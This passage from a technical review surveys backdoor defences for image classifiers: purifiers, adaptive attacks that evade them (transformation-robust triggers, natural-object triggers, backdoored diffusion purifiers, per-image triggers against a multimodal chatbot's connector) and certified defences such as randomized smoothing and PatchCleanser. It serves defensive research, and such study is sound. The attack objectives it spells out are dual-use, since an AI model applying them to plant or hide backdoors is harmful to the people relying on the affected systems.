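or about one image in 1,100. Suppose a service processes a million images, ten of which carry a trigger. Lite-BD would correct about nine of the ten and cause about 85,000 new errors on the others. Even with triggered errors costing 100 times as much, it would be far from worthwhile.

The same calculation for the other defences in that test gives these break-even shares:

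| Defence | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Equal costs | Triggered errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 86.5% | 91.1% | 8.5% | 0.09% |
| Lite-BD, SwinIR | 84.7% | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0.11% |
| ShrinkPad | 69.9% | 38.6% | 39% | 0.6% |
| ZIP | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74% | 2.8% |
| SampDetox | 76.3% | 3.4% | 85% | 5.2% |

ZIP had the best clean accuracy of the five defences but one of the highest break-even shares, because it recovered almost none of the triggered images. These figures are for a 6×6 patch trigger, against which ZIP and SampDetox performed badly. Both would do much better against WaNet.

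Defenders seldom know whether a model has a backdoor. If the chance is 10%, the share of triggered images sent to a backdoored model must be ten times the break-even figure for a defence to be worth using. If a successful attack does as much harm as an error on a clean image, Lite-BD would then be worth using only if at least 85% of the images sent to a backdoored model carried a trigger. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the figure would be 0.9%. This assumes that the defence reduces a clean model's accuracy as much as a backdoored model's.

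Triggers are probably rare in most uses, since an attacker may need only one success. The case for purification therefore depends mainly on how much harm that success would do. An 8.5-point loss of accuracy is hard to justify in a photo-sorting program. In a door lock or a car, an error on a triggered image may do far more harm than 100 ordinary errors, although ordinary errors are also dangerous in a car.

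### Running time and number of predictions

Yu and colleagues timed six defences on 50 Imagenette photographs of 256×256 pixels, using an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics card for data centres.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.005 | 101 MB |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 452 MB |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5,765 MB |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 1,579 MB |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 1,737 MB |
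| DataElixir | 15.3 | 1,632 MB |

At these speeds, ShrinkPad would process 1,000 photographs in about 5 seconds, while SampDetox would take nearly three and a half hours. The diffusion-based methods are slow because they run a large network many times for each image, so they suit occasional checks better than live video.

REFINE took Chen and colleagues about 37 minutes in total on CIFAR-10, nearly all of it spent training the U-Net. Classifying 10,000 images then took 6.3 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds each. The U-Net is specific to one classifier, so a user who replaces the classifier must train a new U-Net.

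A user of a paid online service may care more about the number of predictions than about running time. ShrinkPad, ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify need only one prediction, for the transformed image. BDMAE needs about 47, so it is expensive in this setting even though it runs faster than ZIP.

The number of predictions Lite-BD makes depends on the image. It makes two if resizing changes the class. Otherwise it also tests n frequency bands, which brings the total to n + 2 (12 with ten bands) if none of them changes the class. Clean images, which are the most common, usually pass every test and so need the most predictions.

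Lite-BD's published average of 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image probably understates its running time on clean images. Miah and Bi list a separate time for each attack, which suggests that they timed triggered images. BadNets images took 0.02 seconds because resizing was usually enough, while SIG and low-frequency attack images took 0.11 and 0.12 seconds because they usually required the frequency tests. A clean image that goes through all the tests should take about as long as those last two types.

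## How do adaptive attacks defeat these defences?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker planted a trigger without considering how the defender would process the image. An adaptive attacker plans for the defence, and may train the network to recognise transformed triggers, choose a trigger that looks like ordinary content, or tamper with the purifier.

### Training on transformed triggers

ShrinkPad stops the BadNets attack because the network has seen the patch at only one position and size. Li and colleagues, who proposed the defence, showed in the same paper that an attacker can get round it by randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned images before training, so that the network learns to respond to the patch in many forms.

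In slightly simplified form, the attacker looks for network weights w that minimise

E[L(C(x; w), y)] + E_θ E[L(C(T_θ(x_p); w), y_target)]

Here C(x; w) is the network's prediction for image x, and the loss L grows as the prediction gets further from the label. T_θ transforms the triggered image x_p with random settings θ, such as whether to flip it and how many pixels to shrink it by. The first term keeps accuracy high on clean images. The second averages the loss over all the settings (an expectation over transformations), so it is low only if the trigger works under most of them. Computing the full average would take too long, so Li and colleagues drew one random setting for each poisoned image.

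The adaptive attack used random flips and shrinking by up to 4 pixels, and the models were then tested on CIFAR-10 against the same transformations. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Network | Standard attack, ShrinkPad | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, flip | Adaptive attack, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | VGG-19 | 1.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
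| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | VGG-19 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Blended | ResNet-34 | 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 3.7 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 4.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |

Flipping had cut the standard BadNets attack's success rate to about 1%, but it had no effect on the adaptive version. ShrinkPad's random placement gave no protection either, because the attacker had trained on the whole range of placements. Li and colleagues later noted in their paper on physical attacks that an adaptive attack is easy to design once the attacker knows which transformations the defender uses.

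Adapting the label-consistent attack lowered its success rate on an undefended VGG-19 from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that this attack poisoned too few images for the network to learn a moving trigger well. It marked a quarter of the images in one class, about 1,250, whereas BadNets poisoned a quarter of the training set. A defence that an attacker can defeat may therefore still force them to poison more data.

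This kind of training can work only if the transformation leaves some trace of the trigger. If a purifier made a triggered image identical to its clean version, no network could give the two different labels. ShrinkPad moves and blurs a patch but leaves it visible, so the network can learn to recognise the transformed patch.

Later tests of the attack, under the name PhysicalBA, gave mixed results. After ShrinkPad, it succeeded on 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images in tests by Yu and colleagues but only 13.7% in tests by Chen and colleagues, even though a member of Chen's group had helped devise it. ShrinkPad hardly reduced clean accuracy on their two PhysicalBA models, which suggests that the networks were trained on similarly transformed images. It is unclear why the trigger survived less well than in the original test. The 100% figure probably represents the attacker's best case, in which the training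 transformations closely match the defence.

### Why the same triggers work through a camera

Photographing a trigger changes its size and position, as ShrinkPad does, so training on random transformations prepares the network for a camera too.

Li and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 images, and the standard BadNets attack failed on these photographs. The model trained with the adaptive attack classified every photograph they showed as the target class, "deer". The adaptive trigger also worked in photographs of things quite unlike the training images. However, they showed only a few photographs and gave no success rate, so the results show that the attack can work on photographs but not how often.

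Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence in *FIGhost*. Their trigger is a red heart drawn on a traffic sign in fluorescent ink, which is invisible except under ultraviolet light. They photographed the heart under different conditions and used software to generate intermediate versions. They then added these varied hearts to training images, so the model was again trained over a range of transformations.

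The experiments used 104 photographs of real signs to test two object detectors and two models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker aimed to hide a sign, make a blank sign look like a real one, or make the model misread a sign. The success rate was at least 94.2% for every model and aim, on each of two training datasets. All the photographs in the main test were taken from 5 metres away under steady light. Beyond 20 metres, the success rate fell considerably because the sign was too small in the picture.

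Yuan and colleagues also tried two defences. STRIP reduced the average attack success rate by only 2.9 percentage points, partly because the heart sits on the main object, where the image that STRIP blends in can obscure it. JPEG compression made almost no difference, but they also compressed the training images, so the models could learn the compressed trigger. The test does not show how compression would affect a trigger learned uncompressed, though the effect might be small because a solid red heart has little fine detail to lose.

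They did not test ShrinkPad or a diffusion purifier. The trigger already tolerates changes in size and lighting, so a small change of position would probably not stop it.

### Triggers that look like normal content

Purifiers work by removing things that do not belong in the picture. An attacker can avoid them by choosing a trigger that does belong.

BATT uses a rotation of the whole image as its trigger, so a purifier has no added pattern to remove. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the attack still succeeded on at least 98.6% of images after ShrinkPad, BDMAE or ZIP was applied.

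The way each defence works explains these results. ShrinkPad changes the size and position of the image but keeps its angle. BDMAE looks for regions that its autoencoder restores differently from the original, but tilting an object doesn't create such a region. ZIP guides its restoration with a blurred copy of the image, which preserves the tilt.

A defender could rotate the image, but they do not know the trigger angle. Rotating a clean image to that angle could activate the backdoor by accident.

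BTI-DBF, the trigger-reconstruction method that Chen and colleagues also tested, was much more effective. It reduced BATT's success rate to 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and 6.9% on ImageNet, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.6 points. BTI-DBF does not depend on the trigger looking out of place, which may explain why it worked better against BATT. However, it did poorly against several other attacks.

Ordinary objects can also be triggers. Yuan and colleagues list earlier attacks that used traffic cones, footballs and balloons. A generative model has probably learned to generate such objects, so it may restore them faithfully. SampDetox had this problem with a trigger made of two natural pictures, and BDFirewall failed when the trigger was the colour of a car.

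*ODPure* tested a familiar object as a trigger against a purifier for object detectors. The defence makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths, repairs each copy with a diffusion model, and runs the detector on it. If at least roughly ten copies produce a box of the same class in about the same place, ODPure keeps the box with the highest confidence. This assumes that real objects are detected consistently across the copies, while a trigger's effects appear in only some of them. TeCo uses the same inconsistency to detect triggers.

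The designers first used a chessboard pattern as the trigger. For the adaptive tests, they used two other triggers, a sticker of a Poké Ball (a red and white ball from a video game) and a plain white square. They hoped the diffusion model would mistake the ball for a real object, and that the white square would have too little detail for the corruptions to destroy. The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after the defence, averaged across two datasets and two detectors.

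| Attacker's aim | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's class | 92 → 9 | 94 → 33 | 91 → 65 |
| Hide an object | 87 → 23 | 83 → 25 | 76 → 41 |
| Create a false object | 90 → 0 | 98 → 16 | 87 → 49 |

The white square was the hardest trigger to remove, and the Poké Ball survived better than the chessboard. Low-frequency and solid triggers also withstood blur and compression in earlier tests. The white square was smaller than the chessboard for two of the three aims and the same size for the third, so size does not explain why it was harder to remove.

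The main text of *ODPure* states that the defence reduces the white square's success rate by over 60%, but the detailed results do not support this. The largest reduction was from 86.6% to 38.5% (48 percentage points, or 56% in relative terms), and most of the others were much smaller.

Despite these weaknesses, ODPure preserved ordinary detection far better than ZIP. In attacks meant to change an object's class, ZIP reduced the chessboard trigger's success rate to 2.8% on one model, but it also lowered the detector's accuracy score from 52.8% to 30.6%. ODPure reduced the success rate to 1.5% and kept the accuracy score at 52.0%. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, so its designers suggest using it for offline checks.

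### Purifiers that carry a backdoor

Most generative purifiers rely on a model that someone else trained. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this with DIFF2, which plants the backdoor in a diffusion model and leaves the classifier untouched. They studied purifiers for adversarial examples, but SampDetox and ZIP clean images in a similar way.

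The attacker first computes a faint pattern that misleads ordinary classifiers when blended into an image. A normal diffusion model would remove most of this pattern. The attacker therefore trains the diffusion model to preserve it, while still restoring other images properly. Together, the two steps aim to minimise

L_diff(x) + λ₁·L_diff(x_r) + λ₂·L(f(x_r), y_target)

L_diff is the diffusion model's usual loss for predicting noise, and x_r is image x with the pattern. The first term keeps the model useful on clean images, and the second makes it restore the pattern along with the image. The third term makes the pattern mislead f, a classifier the attacker uses as a stand-in for the victim's. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

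These are the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| | Normal diffusion model | Backdoored diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| Triggered images misclassified, no particular target | 11.6 | 81.7 |
| Triggered images assigned to the target class | 10.4 | 78.4 |

With the normal purifier, the classifier made about as many errors on triggered images as on clean ones, but with the backdoored purifier it misclassified most triggered images. Checking the purifier's accuracy on clean images and adversarial examples would reveal almost no sign of the backdoor.

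Adding more noise did not reduce the attack's success rate, which stayed at about 78% as Li, Pang and colleagues increased the number of noise steps from 25 to 125. That range includes the heaviest setting in SampDetox. With a normal purifier, by contrast, more noise usually removes more of the trigger.

The attack works well only when its pattern covers the whole image, and a 16×16 version on 32×32 images had hardly any effect. It also depends on the victim's classifier resembling the stand-in. When the stand-in was a convolutional network and the victim used a vision transformer, only 35.4% of triggered images were misclassified, and the targeted version did no better than with a normal diffusion model.

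Li, Pang and colleagues did not test whether a backdoored purifier would preserve a trigger planted in a classifier. The training objective suggests it could, because the second term works for any pattern the attacker chooses. An attacker who supplied both the classifier and the purifier could make them work together.

DIFF2 also shows that users whose classifier has no backdoor may introduce a weakness by adding a downloaded purifier as a precaution. Training the purifier themselves avoids this but takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning a trustworthy model takes less, but Li, Pang and colleagues describe a version of the attack that poisons some of the fine-tuning images. Defenders who collect those images from the internet would be exposed to it.

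### Recomputing the trigger to get past the defence

An attacker who uses a fixed trigger has to plan for the defence before handing over the model. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can adapt afterwards.

One attack targets a chatbot that accepts pictures. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small network called a connector converts these into a form the language model can use. People often download these three parts separately. The attacker plants a backdoor only in the connector, so that pictures mapped to a small region of its numerical space make the chatbot produce a chosen phrase.

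The attacker computes a different small change for each picture to move its numerical representation into that region, so there is no fixed pattern to recognise or remove. They compute the change on their own copy of the system and alter each pixel value by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. If the defender adds JPEG compression, the attacker can compute a new change that still works after compression, without modifying the connector again.

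The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Setting | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Quality 75 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| JPEG | Quality 50 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
| JPEG | Quality 30 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Blur | 0.5 pixels | 29.5 | 98.0 |
| Blur | 1 pixel | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Blur | 1.5 pixels | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 6 bits | 98.9 | 99.0 |
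| Fewer brightness levels | 5 bits | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 4 bits | 0.0 | 99.0 |

JPEG compression was highly effective against attacks that did not account for it (third column), but attackers who did account for it recovered most of their success. Stronger compression still had some effect, but even at quality 30 it stopped fewer than a fifth of these adaptive attacks.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the exact transformation, and they did not test a diffusion purifier. When they optimised pictures in a similar way against a connector without a backdoor, the chatbot still produced the exact phrase 81.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the full attack. The method is therefore close to an ordinary adversarial example, and the backdoor makes it more reliable.

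### What happened with adversarial examples

Adaptive attacks had already defeated defences against adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, all reported as resisting attackers who knew the network and the defence. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's calculations, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

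Some defences disrupted the gradients an attacker uses to decide how to alter an image. These gradients measure how a small change to each pixel affects the network's output. Some of the defences included steps such as compression, which have no useful gradient, while others made random changes, so the gradient differed on every run.

Athalye and colleagues overcame each obstacle. A purifier should leave the image looking almost the same, so they ran it as usual but treated it as having no effect when calculating the gradient. For random transformations, they averaged the gradients over many samples. This is expectation over transformations again, applied to an image rather than a network's weights.

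Two of the defeated defences transformed the input much like those in earlier sections. Guo, Rana and colleagues compressed images or processed them in other ways, and Xie, Wang and colleagues randomly resized and padded them, as ShrinkPad does. The new attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with either defence.

The comparison with backdoors is close but not exact. For an adversarial example, the weights w are fixed, and the attacker looks for an image change δ that minimises

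E_θ L(C(T_θ(x + δ); w), y_target)

A backdoor attacker can minimise almost the same expression by changing the model's weights w, as in the training objective for ShrinkPad. Because they shape the model as well as the image, they do not need to find an existing weakness. They can make the trigger as large and simple as they like, and the same trigger can work on every image.

An attacker who shapes the model can apply the transformation to images containing the trigger and train the network on the results. This does not require the transformation's gradient, so compression steps and random choices do not prevent it.

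A backdoor attacker usually has to act first, because the defender can choose a transformation after receiving the model, when the attacker can no longer retrain it. Someone making adversarial examples can study the finished defence before attacking. The connector attack combines the advantages of both, because the attacker shapes part of the model in advance and adjusts each image later.

### How good are the adaptive tests?

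An adaptive test is only as informative as the attack it uses. The table summarises tests from this and earlier sections.

| Defence | Who designed the attack | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping and ShrinkPad | The defence's designers | Trained on the same transformations | BadNets succeeded on 100% of images |
| Februus | The defence's designers | Tried to keep the trigger out of the heatmap | The defence mostly held |
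| STRIP | The defence's designers | Trained the model to be uncertain about blends | Evaded STRIP, but left visible signs |
| STRIP | Costales and colleagues | Matched the original entropy | Evaded STRIP without those signs |
| REFINE | The defence's designers | Trained with a U-Net and shuffled table of their own | About 1% success |
| ODPure | The defence's designers | Chose a different trigger | 7% to 73% success |
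| JPEG, blur and fewer brightness levels | The attack's designers | Optimised each image through the defence | 82.5% to 99% success |

Most of these tests were run by the people who proposed the defence. That does not make them weak, as the ShrinkPad result shows, but designers have little incentive to keep improving an attack that has already failed. It took a different group, for example, to build an attack without the warning signs that STRIP looks for.

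A test is strong only if the attacker uses what they know about the defence. ODPure's attacker knows how the defence works but only picks a new trigger, and does not train the detector on triggered images that the defence has corrupted and repaired. REFINE's test has a similar gap, so the most direct attack on each defence remains untested.

Testing that attack need not take long. Even at SampDetox's 6.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, processing 500 triggered images, 1% of the training set, would take less than an hour. If the trigger still had no effect on a network trained on the processed images, that would be much better evidence for the defence than a test with a standard BadNets model.

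Independent groups have often retested these defences, but mainly with standard attacks. One exception is PhysicalBA, an adaptive attack whose success rate on CIFAR-10 after ShrinkPad is applied has ranged from 13.7% to 100%. Because the results vary so much, a single adaptive test is weak evidence for or against a defence.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a better template for such tests in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, although they studied adversarial examples rather than backdoors. They tested purifiers for AI agents that read web pages and photographs. Before comparing published purifiers, they checked that their own versions of them roughly reproduced the original results. They also replicated their main findings on separate images and a second model.

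Two of their other precautions would be especially useful for backdoor defences. They compared purifiers with simple transformations that reduced clean accuracy by no more than the purifiers did, so that a purifier could not look better merely because it damaged the image more. On pages from a simulated web shop, accuracy under attack was 85.0% with one diffusion purifier and 40.0% with the best comparable simple transformation. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, but had made the altered pictures robust to common web processing.

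They also checked whether their attacks were working properly. For attacks on a known defence, they ran the optimisation three times as long to see whether it would get further, and checked that allowing larger changes did not make the attack less successful. A backdoor researcher could similarly enlarge or strengthen the trigger. If even a trigger that replaced most of the picture failed, the likely cause would be a mistake in the attack.

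Attack settings can matter as much as the choice of defence. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 70.6% against attacks prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. Lin and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under an adaptive attack as an upper limit, since a better attack could reduce it further.

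## Can noise or masking give a guarantee?

An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it cannot rule out attacks nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the classifier's answer on a given image. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both such a proof and a correct answer. Noise and masking both have certified versions. The proofs for noise cover only very faint triggers, while those for masking cover a bold patch, provided the classifier can still recognise the image with parts hidden.

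### How randomized smoothing works

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies randomized smoothing, a form of input fuzzing that takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The paper proves how large a change to the image must be before it can alter the result of the vote.

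Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image with a norm below R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

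R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The formula assumes the worst-case classifier, which is a linear detector matched to the attacker's change, like the one in the earlier noise calculation. For this classifier, a change of norm d lowers the top class's share of the noisy copies from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a change of 0.25 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

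A full-strength 3×3 colour patch has a norm of about 5.2, roughly 16 times this radius. To certify it with the same probabilities, a defender would need σ ≈ 4, which is four times the range from black to white.

Higher confidence in the top class increases the radius only a little. If the classifier gives the same class to all of 100,000 noisy copies, a defender can be 99.9% sure that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of norm 1, and a faint change of 5 brightness levels across a small colour image has norm 1.1, so both are still outside the radius.

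Smoothing also requires the classifier to recognise noisy images. Li and colleagues' classifier already got most CIFAR-10 images wrong at about a third of the noise level σ = 0.25. A classifier therefore usually needs training on noisy images before smoothing is useful, and a user who buys a finished model may be unable to do that training.

### What noise at test time leaves open

For a model with fixed weights, adding a trigger smaller than R cannot change the smoothed prediction, even if the model has a backdoor. But the proof compares two images under the same weights, so it does not cover how poisoned training data shaped those weights. The poisoning could already have made the model misclassify the image without a trigger.

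A certificate can also apply to the attacker's class. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a 3×3 patch, and the backdoored model labels 99% of the noisy copies "horse". With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is at least 0.58. No change smaller than 0.58 would alter the answer, so the certificate is valid, but removing the patch is a much larger change.

To cover poisoning as well, a proof has to compare the model with the one that would have resulted from different training data.

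### Adding noise to the training data

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as a single function that takes all the training images, their labels and the test image, and outputs a class. Smoothing this function means repeatedly adding noise to the entire input, training a new model each time and taking a vote of the models' predictions.

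Wang and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, with only 100 training images and every pixel either black or white. In each run, every pixel and label had a 10% chance of changing, so noise altered about 7,900 of the 79,284 values. After training 10,000 small networks, they could guarantee a correct answer on 36% of test images if the attacker changed at most two values in total.

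Even the simplest BadNets attack exceeds that limit because it needs three changes, to one pixel in a training image, that image's label and one pixel in the test image. The 36% is also lower than the score of a program that ignored its training data and always answered "1", which would be right about half the time whatever the attacker did. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

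*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) makes many copies of the training set, adds different Gaussian noise to each without changing the labels, trains a model on each copy and combines the models' predictions by vote. It also adds a fixed noise pattern, specific to each model, to the test image, because models trained on noisy images perform poorly on clean ones. On Imagenette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

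If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r training images, the guarantee holds when

‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The changes to all the poisoned images count together, so the guarantee covers only smaller triggers as the number of poisoned images grows. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models that all agree, the limit on the trigger's norm is about 0.49/√r, where r is the number of poisoned images. The guarantee therefore covers a pattern with a norm of 0.1 in at most 24 training images. A full-strength colour patch in 100 training images would exceed the limit by a factor of about 100.

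Weber and colleagues tested a one-pixel trigger, a four-pixel trigger and a noise overlay, all with a norm of 0.1. On a 32×32 colour image, an overlay that weak changes each value by less than half a brightness level on average. They fine-tuned pretrained models on only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the Imagenette images. The table gives the range across the three triggers, in per cent. The last two columns include only images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinary model.

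| Images | Models trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Recovered accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6–41.2 | 23.1–24.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5 | 56.7–56.8 | 42.8–42.9 | 24.1–24.5 |
| Imagenette | 200 | 93.0–94.8 | 91.5–91.8 | 29.9–38.6 | 9.2–15.9 |

RAB reduces clean accuracy only a little, but it certifies at most a quarter of the images even against these tiny triggers. Weber and colleagues also found a way to calculate the vote exactly, without training many models, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by its most similar training images. This method certified less than 2% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

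The guarantee also does not cover wrong labels. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some 7s and labels them as 3s. RAB's proof compares the resulting model with one trained on the same 7s without the trigger but still labelled as 3s, so it does not show that the model withstands the false labels.

### Combining guarantees through differential privacy

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) allows the attacker to do more during training. The attacker can add or remove up to a fixed number of training examples, with any content and labels, and can also make a small change to the test image.

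The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique that researchers developed to stop a program's output from revealing whether any one person's data was included. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets X and X′ and any set of outcomes B,

P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε·P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ

When ε and δ are small, changing a few examples has little effect on the probability of any outcome, which limits how much an attacker can gain by changing them. The framework calculates the smallest possible δ for every ε, once for the training procedure and once for the noise on the test image. It then combines the two results into one guarantee.

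The calculation is easiest to follow with Deep Partition Aggregation, a training method that splits the training examples into separate groups and trains one model on each, so changing an example affects only one model. Suppose there are 100 models, and 90% of all their predictions on noisy copies of an image are "dog". An attacker who changes 10 training examples controls at most 10 models.

In the worst case, those 10 models had always answered "dog" and now never do. The remaining 90 models must then answer "dog" on 80/90 ≈ 88.9% of their noisy copies. If the attacker also changes the test image by a norm of d, "dog" still wins as long as

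0.9·Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.889) − d/σ) > 0.5

For σ = 0.25, this holds up to d ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.32 without poisoning, so ten altered training examples lower the limit only modestly in this case. The limit is still far too small to cover a visible patch on the test image.

The framework also works with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on the weights at every step and adds noise. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers obtained guarantees against joint changes to the training data and the test image, using ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. For poisoning alone, their analysis of DP-SGD certified more than an earlier one. The method is hard to rank against RAB because its results are curves rather than single figures and cover a different kind of attacker.

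One MNIST experiment limited the change to the test image to a norm of 0.2, but the colour patch has a norm 26 times as large. Certification with DP-SGD also requires training many models, and more passes through the data weaken the guarantee.

The researchers also found a mistake in an earlier certificate by Liu, Cullen and colleagues. Its proof bounded the influence of several changed examples on a training step by the influence of a single example, but their combined influence can be larger.

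### How PatchCleanser masks a patch twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proposes a defence against adversarial patches, which are small printed patterns that mislead a classifier trained without a backdoor. The defence assumes a limit on the patch's area rather than its norm, so the patch can contain any pattern at full strength.

The defender chooses a set of masks such that any patch up to a given size fits completely under at least one of them. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, the largest patch is 32 pixels wide (2% of the image's area), and the defender wants six mask positions in each direction. The masks then move in steps of

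(224 − 32 + 1)/6 ≈ 32.2, rounded up to 33 pixels

and must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks.

A mask that covers the patch should reveal the true class, but the defender does not know which mask that is. PatchCleanser finds out by masking twice:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the results. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If not, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the resulting predictions agree, it returns their class.
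3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common class from step 1.

A clean image usually needs only 36 predictions. Each mask tested in step 2 requires another 36, so the maximum is about 1,300.

The guarantee requires that one mask, m*, cover the whole patch and that the classifier classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues call the second condition two-mask correctness. The pairs include each mask paired with itself, which is equivalent to applying it once.

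With m* in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. Every prediction that involves m* is therefore correct, whatever other mask is present. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

- **Step 1.** If all the predictions agree, they agree with the one for m*, which is correct.
- **Step 2.** If all the predictions for some mask agree, they include the one in which m* is the second mask. Their shared class is therefore correct.
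- **Step 3.** Suppose the most common class is wrong. Then m* gave a different prediction, so step 2 tested it. All its second-round predictions were correct and therefore agreed, so PatchCleanser would have returned the true class before reaching step 3.

On 1,000-class ImageNet, PatchCleanser achieved 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% clean accuracy, mainly because they required networks that process small areas of the image separately.

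### Why the proof also covers backdoors

This proof does not depend on how the classifier was trained. If one mask covers the trigger completely, no trigger pixels reach the backdoored model, so it responds as it would to the clean image with the same mask. The guarantee therefore holds for a backdoored model that meets the two conditions, regardless of how many training images the attacker poisoned, whether their labels were wrong, or whether the trigger differs from image to image.

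The backdoored model itself must pass the two-mask correctness test. A user with labelled clean images can check this without knowing the trigger or the weights. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself, so checking 1,000 images takes 666,000 predictions. This is expensive on a paid service, but the user does it only once.

The check would also catch masks that happen to resemble the trigger. If the trigger is a grey square and the masks are grey, masking a clean image could activate the backdoor. The image would then fail the check and not be certified.

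A certified accuracy of 62% is an estimate that the model will classify 62% of similar images correctly under any attack within the limits. Defenders cannot use it to tell which incoming images are safe, because the check requires the true class and an image without the trigger.

### Why PatchCleanser did poorly against backdoors

*Mask and Restore* compared BDMAE with PatchCleanser on backdoored models whose triggers were small patches and icons. Each cell gives clean accuracy, recovered accuracy and attack success as percentages.

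| Images | PatchCleanser | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 / 43.9 / 55.0 | 57.6 / 86.1 / 1.9 |
| Faces | 93.0 / 43.0 / 56.9 | 50.7 / 94.7 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 79.6 / 45.7 / 49.4 | 54.1 / 79.3 / 0.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 78.9 / 43.4 / 52.3 | 52.1 / 78.0 / 0.1 |

The attacks still succeeded about half the time, although a single mask could cover most of these triggers. This is consistent with the proof, because many of the images evidently lacked two-mask correctness. *Mask and Restore* explains that the second mask sometimes made the classifier predict a class that was neither the true class nor the target class. A single such error makes the correct mask fail step 2. PatchCleanser then returns the most common class from step 1, which is usually the target class because most masks leave the trigger visible.

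Even a low error rate makes it much less likely that every prediction is correct. Suppose the correct mask is in place and the classifier classifies the image correctly under 98% of second masks. If the errors were independent, all 36 predictions would be correct only 0.98³⁶ ≈ 48% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on difficult images, which would make the figure somewhat higher.
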